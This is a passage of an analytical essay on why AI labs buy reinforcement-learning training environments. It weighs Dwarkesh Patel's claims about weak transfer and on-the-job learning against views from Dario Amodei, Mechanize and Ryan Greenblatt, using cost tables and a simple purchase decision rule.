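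Patel's concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. The purchases he lists are mostly for common tools. If it makes sense to teach those in advance even to a model that could learn them later, buying the environments doesn't show that a lab expects poor learning. His point about company-specific knowledge may well be right, but it concerns skills that labs aren't buying environments for. Whether teaching common tools in advance saves enough to explain the spending depends on what the alternatives cost.

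### Weak transfer and weak on-the-job learning

Patel's conclusion combines two beliefs, that training on one kind of work does little for others and that models learn poorly on the job. A lab could hold either belief without the other. A model trained only in an Excel clone might do well in Google Sheets from the first day but learn nothing from a customer's corrections. Another might start badly in Google Sheets but improve steadily with correction.

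Many of Patel's complaints about current models concern learning on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a June 2025 essay in which Patel described writing with a language model. Its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and improved as he corrected them, but the model lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. It evidently could learn what he wanted but couldn't retain it, and better transfer from its training wouldn't necessarily fix that.

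What a lab should buy depends on both beliefs:

| | Expects poor on-the-job learning | Expects good on-the-job learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects narrow transfer** | Environments for every kind of work it wants to sell | Environments for common work, with models learning the rest from customers |
| **Expects broad transfer** | A varied sample of work, accepting that models won't retain what each customer teaches | A smaller sample, enough to make models useful from the first day |

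Buying an Excel clone could make sense in all four cases. The cases differ in how many environments the lab buys and how similar those environments are, so purchases of Excel clones alone don't reveal which case is real.

A third explanation is that models need an enormous amount of practice to learn anything. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A lab might buy thousands of spreadsheet tasks because a few dozen aren't enough to teach spreadsheets, even if the skill then transfers well to other software.

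Mowshowitz also quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply to the June 2025 essay. Greenblatt thinks on-the-job learning is a matter of degree. He believes people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. If he is right, there may be no single moment when models go from being unable to learn on the job to learning as people do.

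Patel's own forecast weakens his claim that environments are pointless if models will soon learn on the job. In December 2025 he predicted that labs would release something they called continual learning, meaning lasting on-the-job learning, within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Practice in common software would be useful for most of that time.

### The next product or the longer run

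A lab that expects models to learn well on the job by 2029 still needs a model it can sell in 2027. Customers want one that can use Excel now, and a competitor may offer it. The lab's orders for environments are therefore evidence of what it expects its next few models to need. Patel's conclusion that models will *continue* to learn poorly requires evidence about a longer period, and quarterly payments to vendors provide very little of that.

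Patel drew a similar inference from Anthropic's purchases of computing power in a February 2026 interview with its chief executive, Dario Amodei (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei thought there was about an even chance that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that revenue might arrive a year or more after the technology, and that a company whose purchases assumed earlier revenue could go bankrupt.

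Anthropic ordered less computing than Amodei's hopes alone would suggest, because ordering too much could be ruinous. With environments, buying too few is the greater risk, because it could leave a model unable to do work that customers want, while buying a few too many wastes only a modest amount of money. In both cases the purchases depend on the consequences of being wrong as well as on what the lab thinks is most likely.

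### Amodei's answer

In the same interview, Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack and other tools if models are becoming able to learn on the fly. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said it gathers this data "because we want to generalize", not to teach every possible skill. He said developers had earlier pretrained models on a broad range of text for the same reason.

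Amodei also disagreed that on-the-job learning is far away. He said that training, combined with what models can learn within a session, might be enough for his "country of geniuses", and he saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he had already said in August 2025, before Patel's December essay, that there was evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". It also reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

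Anthropic's spending doesn't conflict with what Amodei told Patel. The company, which Wing calls the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, could buy all of them and still believe exactly what Amodei said. Amodei has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and a company's spending can be a better guide to its beliefs than its chief executive's interviews, but that supports Patel's argument only if the spending and the interviews conflict.

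Amodei's account of how a model might learn a job also gives Anthropic a reason to buy computer-use environments. Patel asked when AI could match a video editor who has spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei imagined a model that uses a computer to watch earlier interviews, read audience reactions, study the history of edits and question Patel's staff. He said unreliable computer use was one obstacle to this. A model needs to use a browser reliably to reach much of the material it would learn from, so training in a browser may be a step towards on-the-job learning.

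### Patel's view in 2026

In December 2025 Patel took this kind of spending as a sign that labs expected poor generalisation, but by June 2026 he was interpreting it differently. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the labs as betting that training on millions of tasks in thousands of diverse environments will produce general problem-solving ability. Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether RL will generalise well enough, and separately discusses how models could retain what they learn at work.

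He also writes that RL training in environments has made models competent enough to start gaining real-world experience, which later methods could turn into lasting skill. This is close to Amodei's position and hard to reconcile with the December claim that such training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job.

Patel still doubts that the labs' bet will succeed, partly because Amodei said that models may do worse with longer stretches of text than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks may not transfer to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since Amodei was discussing how much text a model can handle at once, and a model can fail at that for reasons unrelated to transfer.

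His stronger evidence is that models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding, even though it is often easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item or booked an event. Patel thinks this is because a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a code repository, but can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's real site. Someone has to build a copy of the site first, which takes a lot of labour.

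If coding practice transferred strongly to operating software through a screen, the shortage of such copies would matter less. But Patel notes other possible causes of the slow progress. Models see far less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. The slow progress suggests limited transfer between coding and operating software, which are quite different kinds of work, but it can't show how far practice in one office program carries over to another.

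## The view that labs buy variety in order to get broad transfer

Labs may be buying many environments because they expect enough variety to produce general skill. Something like this happened in pretraining. Models trained on a narrow range of text did poorly on other kinds, but training on much of the internet produced models that could do tasks they weren't specifically trained for.

People who hold this view can agree with Dwarkesh Patel that transfer is narrow today. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, write that RL on a few specialised environments produces abilities that "generalize poorly". They disagree with Patel's December 2025 essay about what happens as the number of environments grows. A lab that agreed with them would buy many environments even though it knew its current models transfer badly.

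Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, which sells environments, so they would profit if labs believed them. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers to build more environments.

### The GPT-3 analogy

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model on general text, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each job, such as translation. GPT-3 could often do a new job after reading a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It is a limited kind of on-the-job learning, since the model loses the skill when the session ends.

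Barnett and colleagues think RL in 2025 resembled language modelling before GPT-3. They expect labs to move from a few environments to thousands of diverse ones, and they expect the resulting models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They also say GPT-3 often outperformed fine-tuned models, which somewhat overstates its results, since it beat them on some tests but fell well short on others.

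Anthropic's Dario Amodei draws the same comparison with earlier models. In Patel's February 2026 interview, he recalled that GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction didn't help much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. He thinks RL is following the same course, from maths contests to code to many other tasks.

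Variety is more expensive in RL than in pretraining for two reasons. First, people had already written the pretraining text for their own reasons, so developers got its variety almost for free, whereas someone has to build each RL environment and its graders. Second, RL extracts much less information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model has a correct answer to compare its prediction with at every token. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, a whole rollout yields one score, which carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average at a pass rate of 2%.

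### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues measure RL data by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these problems would take a person working nonstop about six years. GPT-3's training text would have taken tens of thousands of years to write.

R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Barnett and colleagues consider a run 1,000 times larger, comparable to the pretraining of a leading model in 2025. If a lab repeated each task in that run as often as DeepSeek did, it would need 1,000 times as much practice material, or about 6,000 years' worth. They round this to 10,000 years and admit there is little data on how often future labs will reuse tasks.

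They compare the total to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, each about 10,000 years of human effort. But a year of work on a software project is around 2,000 hours, while the RL estimate uses years of 8,760 hours. The practice material would therefore equal more than four such projects, though the difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

The length of each task matters much more. At the prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, 10,000 years of practice would cost:

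| Time a person needs per task | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 per task | Cost at $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.05 billion | $210 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| 1 hour | 88 million | $17.5 billion | $175 billion |
| 8 hours | 11 million | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| 160 hours | 550,000 | $110 million | $1.1 billion |

Only the longest tasks fit the budgets labs have discussed, and a task that takes a person a month would probably cost more than $2,000 to make by hand.

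A bigger problem with using the estimate to predict transfer is that it only gives the amount of practice that would use up a pretraining-sized computing budget. It doesn't show that general skill would appear at 10,000 years of practice, or rule out that it could appear at 500.

### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues propose making tasks from existing software to get this much practice at a reasonable price. In replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of a program and writes its own version, which passes only if it behaves identically to the original. They suggest starting with simple command-line tools, such as those implementing obscure encryption algorithms, and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

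The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them. The model also gets long projects in which it must read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep going after setbacks. Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that replication would lead to full automation of labour, because a model could become excellent at programming without becoming good at management.

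This last concession weakens the analogy with GPT-3. An encryption tool and a game are very different programs, but building either one has the model practise writing code to match a specification. A million such tasks would provide the volume of GPT-3's training text without its variety, unless skills like noticing mistakes carry over to work outside software. Barnett and colleagues hope for some carry-over but give no evidence of it.

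*MirrorCode*, a public test of replication that Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, requires models to rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. The model can run the original program and read its documentation, but Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that the model can't pass by storing the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

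Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models have improved at replication, and automatic graders can score it. But the labs haven't disclosed whether they train on replication tasks, and the benchmark doesn't test whether such training improves performance on other tasks. Models may also remember some of the original code from pretraining, although they rebuilt several programs without showing signs of having memorized them.

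### Training skill by skill

Labs could automate a great deal of work with much less transfer than Mechanize expects. Replying to Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter described labs as repeatedly finding a valuable skill that their models lack, building or buying training for it, and including that training in the next big run. The commenter thought this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models remained much less efficient learners than people.

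The commenter also thought transfer might grow as training covered more kinds of work. Claude, for instance, was getting better at Pokémon without having trained on it. The commenter described a possible "escape velocity", where models with enough varied practice would need less and less training for each new skill and eventually learn new skills from a few examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work and each environment improves two of them, with no overlap. A lab would need 500 environments to cover them all. If the number each environment improves instead doubles after every 100 environments, the lab needs only 250. The first 100 cover 200 kinds of work, the next 100 cover another 400, and the last 50 cover the remaining 400. The first 100 purchases look the same in both cases, so an outsider couldn't tell from them which kind of transfer the lab had.

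AI could also speed up the pipeline, since it already helps write the software the pipeline depends on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The commenter argued that if the pipeline still fell short, faster research could produce better learning methods within a few years.

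The commenter didn't claim to know whether this account was closer to the truth than Millidge's, and wanted measurements of:

- the cost of giving every major job the treatment that maths and coding were getting;
- how far that cost would fall as AI took over parts of the pipeline;
- how much models already generalise;
- whether their "generalization radius" is growing as they become more capable and train on more varied material, has levelled off, or depends entirely on pretraining.

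Existing prices allow a rough answer to the first. DeepSeek V3.2's training used 24,667 tasks from GitHub. Giving each of 1,000 occupations that many tasks would cost about $5 billion at $200 a task, or $49 billion at $2,000. The largest labs could afford the lower figure, but the higher one would be a serious expense even for them. If each set of tasks also improved performance in two other occupations, both figures would fall by two-thirds. The last two measurements therefore matter most, but outsiders would struggle to make them because labs keep their training data secret.

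Another commenter objected that a model might learn every separate skill in a manager's job and still be unable to run a year-long project. This commenter expected models in 2030 to complete only about half of the tasks that take people one to three years, which wouldn't be reliable enough to replace managers.

The pipeline argument explains the spending even if no lab believes in a GPT-3 moment. Under this argument, Patel could be right about transfer but wrong to conclude that AGI must be far away, at least if AGI means automating most knowledge work.

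### Greenblatt on the promise of better environments

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, argued that better environments were unlikely to push AI progress well above its existing rate. He was responding to some people who expected a jump because, in their view, labs had so far trained on poor environments and would soon get good ones. Greenblatt argued that labs had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so these improvements already accounted for part of the existing rate. He expected better environments to help sustain that rate over the next year or two.

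In his view, steady trends in AI consist of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and, possibly, large-scale pretraining on text. He thought a third could happen, but good environments seemed unlikely to be it. Even if labs suddenly put much more effort into environments, they would be taking it from other projects that were nearly as useful.

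His argument is about timing and doesn't depend on transfer being narrow. Variety could produce general skill gradually, with no single moment when the change became obvious.

He meant the trend in METR's "time horizon". METR records how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

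One commenter on the September post thought Greenblatt relied too much on METR's trend, which was noisy, covered only about two years and didn't measure what people care about most. Another, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's chatbots and that Google took longer. At that pace, labs would learn to do RL well only in 2026 or 2027, so its main benefits might not show up in the trend yet. This is probably the best objection, because Greenblatt's argument works only if labs have already received a good share of the gains.

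Another respondent raised the possibility that AI revenue would jump once labs had built interfaces for Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop, but ultimately doubted it. Such a jump would come from covering valuable work and wouldn't require broad transfer.

Programmers also disagreed about GPT-5, which some found excellent at long coding jobs and others found nearly useless. One suggested that the difference came from the tool they used, since GPT-5 did far better in OpenAI's own Codex than in the code editor Cursor. A critic of the model took this as evidence that OpenAI had trained it specifically for Codex. If so, its coding skill didn't fully transfer even from one coding tool to another. These were a few users' impressions, though, and the tools differ in other ways that affect performance.

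### How the forecast fared in 2026

Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. In September 2025 he had extrapolated that, in three years, AI would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. By March 2026 he thought public models had already reached a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He explains the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. These tasks are a narrower class than the one in his forecast, but he had still expected the time horizon on them to be only about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, instead of 20 times.

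Other forecasters made similar corrections. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its two forecasters' estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises a guess, made shortly before, that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, even if the faster trend, with a doubling every 3.5 months, lasted only two years, models would have horizons about ten times as long as the older seven-month trend would have produced.

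None of this shows that better environments caused the acceleration. Redwood Research's post treats the results as evidence that RL works better than Greenblatt had thought, but it also mentions better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a long job, and predicts a large increase in pretraining during 2026. Models also have an advantage on easily checked tasks that doesn't come from training, because they can write tests for their own programs and keep fixing whatever fails, for weeks if necessary. Greenblatt may therefore still have been right in September that environments wouldn't produce a sudden jump, although progress was faster than the trend he defended.

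He also found that models' judgment had improved more slowly than their other abilities. He thinks good judgment comes mainly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and doesn't currently transfer well between fields. This is fairly good evidence against broad transfer from RL, since it comes from someone whose main conclusion was that AI had progressed faster than he expected. But it rests on his own experience, not a controlled test.

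### What a GPT-3 moment would look like

People who built language models before GPT-3 had a good way to measure progress, called the loss. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A lower loss means better prediction. It fell smoothly as developers used more computing, over a very wide range, so they could predict the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. They could also measure it on any kind of text without building a grader. Amodei recalled in Patel's interview that researchers had measured how well early models predicted many other kinds of text, which is how they knew that training on fiction transferred poorly.

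The nearest equivalent in RL is the pass rate. Amodei said that Anthropic sees log-linear improvement on a wide variety of RL tasks, meaning each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same amount to the score. Patel had just observed that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, and Amodei gave no figures. Even a published curve would mainly show that models improve at the tasks they are trained on. Pass rates also depend on how hard the tasks are, so 40% in an Excel clone and 40% in a medical records system may represent very different levels of skill.

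In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) thinks this is a problem for the whole field. Researchers test RL methods on standard benchmarks that nobody cares about for their own sake, hoping the gains will transfer to some other, unspecified problem. They have no agreed way to judge from benchmark scores which method is better, and Vinitsky believes this is why they still use variants of PPO after a decade.

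A lab could test the GPT-3 analogy directly by training three copies of a model on the same number of tasks with the same amount of computing. The tasks would come from 10 environments for the first copy, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. The lab would then test each copy on kinds of work that none of them had practised. If variety produces general skill, scores on this unfamiliar work should rise with the number of environments. A GPT-3 moment would also require the best copy to learn new work from a few examples about as well as a model trained specifically for it.

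Academic groups have run smaller experiments on transfer, but none of the leading labs appears to have published such a curve for its own models. Amodei did tell Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. The labs may well have run the full test privately, in which case their orders for environments are based on results that outsiders haven't seen.

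The public evidence from 2026 mostly shows uneven improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, which lean towards maths and programming, reasoning models, which rely heavily on RL, improved two to three times as fast as others. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't trained for this setup. We would expect this result if transfer were narrow, but with only a year of data from before reasoning models, a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

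METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

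There is a similar gap inside the labs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as those they handled in use at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

Missing context, unclear instructions or harder work could explain part of these gaps, so the gaps don't measure transfer from RL alone. Still, the GPT-3 moment Mechanize predicted should have made models good at unfamiliar work as well as at benchmarks, and these results make it unlikely that it had happened by November 2026.

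## The view that environments are cheap insurance

A lab that expects good transfer can still buy environments, because it might be wrong, and the mistake could cost far more than the purchase. Even if Dwarkesh Patel is right that practicing particular skills is pointless for a model that will soon learn on the job, a lab has to order environments before it knows whether its next model will be able to learn that way. If it buys an Excel clone and the next model would have mastered Excel anyway, it loses the cost of the clone and the training. If it doesn't buy one and the model turns out to be bad at Excel, it has a weaker product to sell until it can train another.

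### Mechanize's estimate of computing costs

The price of an environment is only part of its cost, since the lab also pays for computing every time it trains on a task. The figure of $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain cite comes from Mechanize's founders. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the $15 that xAI charged for a million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. They treat this as the opportunity cost of training, because a lab could use the same computing to serve paying customers. They expected rollouts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, so with 64 rollouts per task, one training run would cost

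$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480 \text{ per task}$$

Labs use the same task in several research and production runs. Erdil and colleagues assume five, which makes $2,400.

The result depends heavily on the length of a rollout and the price of a token:

| Rollout | Cost of one rollout | One run of 64 | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens at $15 per million | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
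| 100,000 tokens at $15 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 tokens at $15 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 tokens at $50 | $25 | $1,600 | $8,000 |

The shortest length is typical of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. Mechanize was already seeing about 100,000 tokens on the hardest training tasks in August 2025, and the forecast of 500,000 assumes that length keeps growing fivefold a year. Greenblatt quoted the $50 price for Anthropic's Mythos a year later, in a debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*).

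Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, which actually used 16. With groups of 16, the $2,400 falls to $600.

On this view, labs should pay for good tasks because data and computing are complements, so skimping on one wastes most of the money spent on the other. Suppose a lab can buy a $100 task or a $1,000 task. If computing costs $96 per task, the totals are $196 and $1,096, and the model has to learn 5.6 times as much from the expensive task to justify its price. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, and the model has to learn only 36% more. A worthless task would then waste $2,400 of computing, which is more than the price of most good tasks.

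This explains why a lab would pay for quality, but not why it would buy tasks for a skill it expects its model to gain anyway. Training on an unnecessary task uses as much compute as training on a necessary one, so if Mechanize is right about the cost, the insurance costs more than the vendor charges.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. When Barber and Denain did their interviews some months later, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000.

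### Greenblatt's lower estimate

About two weeks after Mechanize's essay, and without having seen it, Greenblatt estimated that the computing to train on a hard software task cost between $10 and $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. He thought it could be reasonable for a lab to spend as much on an environment as on the computing to train in it, within a factor of ten or so.

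A commenter pointed out that the two estimates agree on the number of rollouts, since five runs of 64 make 320. They differ on the cost of each rollout, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's estimate. Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks with shorter rollouts, and that token prices include a markup that could easily be threefold. Removing that markup alone would reduce Mechanize's total from $2,400 to $800, which is within his range. He accepted that the gap closes for the hardest software tasks, but thought Mechanize had overstated the future price of an average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

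The markup should be subtracted only if the lab could not have sold the computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic was buying short-term computing at well above its usual cost, which suggests it was short of capacity. For a lab in that position, the price customers pay is a reasonable measure of what training costs.

Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, thought Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The reader expected about 100 training steps with 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But that counts the rollouts in a whole training run, which a lab normally spreads over many tasks. The objection holds only if the lab trains on one task repeatedly.

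Greenblatt considered it "non-crazy" for a lab to put 5% of its spending into environments. By his rough figures for 2025, that would be $1.5 billion at OpenAI and $300 million at Anthropic. In his later reply, he expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they have an established process for buying more compute and can't expand their supply of good environments as quickly.

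### When one purchase pays

A simple decision rule shows how little one purchase depends on a lab's view of transfer. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration, since no lab has published how it decides. Suppose an environment costs *c* and the skill it teaches is worth *V* to the lab. There is a chance *s* that the environment works, meaning that training in it produces the skill, and a chance *t* that the model would gain the skill anyway. The purchase helps only if the model wouldn't have gained the skill anyway and the environment works, so buying pays when

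$$(1-t) \times s \times V > c, \quad \text{or} \quad t < 1 - \frac{c}{sV}$$

A price of $1 million is realistic for a good copy of a complex product. Anderson's *Don't build an RL environment startup* reports that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for clones of Salesforce and of Linear, a tool for planning software projects. If *V* is $50 million and *s* is 0.5, buying at $1 million is worthwhile unless *t* is above 96%. Even a lab that is 90% sure its model will learn the skill anyway should buy, because the expected benefit is $2.5 million.

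Other assumptions lower the threshold:

| Cost *c* | Value *V* | Chance it works *s* | Buying pays unless *t* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50 million | 0.5 | 96% |
| $1.84 million | $50 million | 0.5 | 93% |
| $5 million | $50 million | 0.5 | 80% |
| $1 million | $50 million | 0.1 | 80% |
| $1 million | $4 million | 0.5 | 50% |

The $1.84 million includes computing. If the $1 million buys a $300,000 clone of Slack and 350 tasks at $2,000 each, five training runs on those tasks would add $840,000 in computing costs, based on Mechanize's estimate.

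A value of $50 million is easy to justify for a skill that many customers want. Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 15%. At that margin, $50 million of profit requires about $333 million of extra sales, or half a percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Skill at Excel could plausibly bring in that much, but skill at a program that only a few hundred firms use probably couldn't.

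The chance that an environment works may be well below half. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to build buggy copies of websites, and that this has filled the market with useless environments. Even well-known tests have serious flaws. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on data companies, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

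With the original numbers, we can infer from the purchase only that the lab puts *t* below 96%. A lab that expects narrow transfer and puts *t* at 30% would buy, and so would one that puts it at 90%. An observer who thought these two beliefs equally likely before the purchase should still think so afterwards.

The most each lab would pay is much more revealing, at $17.5 million for the lab at 30% and $2.5 million for the lab at 90%. But if several vendors can build the same clone, competition keeps the price near the cost of building it, and both labs pay $1 million. A refusal would also be informative, though labs don't usually announce one, because a lab that accepted these values for the skill and the environment would have to be more than 96% confident to turn the purchase down.

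Even an exact value of *t* wouldn't isolate transfer, because the model might gain the skill from better pretraining data, from examples the lab's own staff wrote, or from learning on the job.

An observer can learn more from repeat orders. 虎嗅网 reports that model developers now calculate their return on purchased data, run ablations, and blacklist vendors who deliver poor data. An ablation compares a model trained with the data to one trained without it, so it measures what the data adds beyond what the model would have learned anyway. If a lab runs this test on an Excel environment and then orders more like it, the model probably learned something from the first batch that it hadn't gained through transfer.

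### Rivals, reliability and reuse

A lab might also buy an environment because a rival could buy exclusive rights to it first. Kourabi and Patel found that most specialist vendors supply their environments under exclusive contracts, and 虎嗅网 describes buyers paying for exclusive ownership of data. A lab that waits to see whether its next model needs training on an environment may no longer be able to buy it.

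However, exclusivity costs four to five times as much, which lowers the threshold in the example from 96% to between 80% and 84%. Exclusivity also protects the buyer only if the environment is hard to replace. Another vendor can build its own Salesforce clone, but can't easily duplicate a private code repository with ten years of bug fixes.

A lab with this motive assumes that the environment would teach a rival's models something they wouldn't learn anyway. But the lab's own models need not transfer poorly. A leading lab might expect to need an environment less than a competitor with weaker models would, and still pay to keep the competitor from getting it.

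Another reason to buy environments is that a skill may transfer without being reliable enough to sell. Suppose a model has never trained on a food-delivery site but gets each step of an order right 95% of the time. If an order takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the model succeeds 36% of the time. If practice raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. Kourabi and Patel say the purpose of training on copied delivery sites is reliable, consistent performance.

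In the decision rule, *t* should therefore be the chance that the model becomes good enough for customers without the environment. That chance could be low even if the model learns most of the skill through transfer. Greenblatt described training similarly in the August 2026 debate. He thinks typical training environments differ a lot from real use, and that transfer plus a small amount of realistic data makes up the difference. A lab that agreed would buy some realistic office environments and rely on transfer for most of the improvement.

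Some evidence counts against reliability as a major motive. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70% and move on to harder ones. A lab paying mainly for reliability would keep training on the task, since customers would notice the remaining failures.

Labs can also use an environment to test whether their model needs training on it. Running the model four times on each of 300 tasks before any training costs about $9,000 at Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout, compared with $144,000 for one training run on them. The lab can skip the training if the model scores well, and otherwise it learns where transfer has failed. Testing is unlikely to explain most purchases, because vendors get far more requests for training environments than for benchmarks.

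The environment may have other uses after that. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save records of earlier rollouts and use them in later stages of training. They can also combine environments, for instance by adding a Slack clone to a programming task so that someone can message the model halfway through and ask for a different feature.

Anderson expects an environment's value to fall towards zero once models have the skill it teaches, because they can then produce unlimited cheap examples themselves. Anderson also expects that if RL generalises at all, clones of ordinary websites will soon stop being useful and vendors will have to build something much harder, such as a detailed simulator of heart surgery.

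### Growing budgets and specialised tasks

Insurance would explain a small, steady budget better than one that is growing fast and increasingly goes to specialised office tasks. If labs had found that their models usually learned new software without practice, they should have needed fewer new environments each year. But a founder told Barber and Denain that enterprise workflows were "going to explode this year". The founder's examples included the accounting and inventory systems that large companies run, which are very different from a browser or a spreadsheet.

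The main reply is that labs' revenue and computing costs also grew. Anthropic's computing costs grew about fourfold in a year, roughly as fast as Wing forecast environment spending would grow. Its revenue grew even faster, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. So environments could have remained a small and fairly constant share of costs.

Revenue growth can also explain why labs buy environments for specialised tasks. Suppose a lab puts *t* at 75% for a program used in insurance claims. A $1 million environment with an even chance of working is then worth buying only if the skill is worth more than $8 million. If the skill was worth $1 million when the lab had few business customers, and its value grew twelvefold with revenue, it would now be worth $12 million. The lab would start buying even though its opinion of transfer hadn't changed.

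This reply makes the insurance view consistent with the growth, but gives no reason to prefer that view to the alternatives. A lab that expected narrow transfer would also buy more as its revenue grew, and would have the same reason to move into specialised software.

The small share of spending that goes to environments is also ambiguous evidence for this view. In the August 2026 debate, Greenblatt estimated that labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, and took this as a sign that data isn't the main driver of progress. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. If data and computing are complements, as Mechanize argues, environments could be cheap but necessary, like oil, and "insurance" would be the wrong description.

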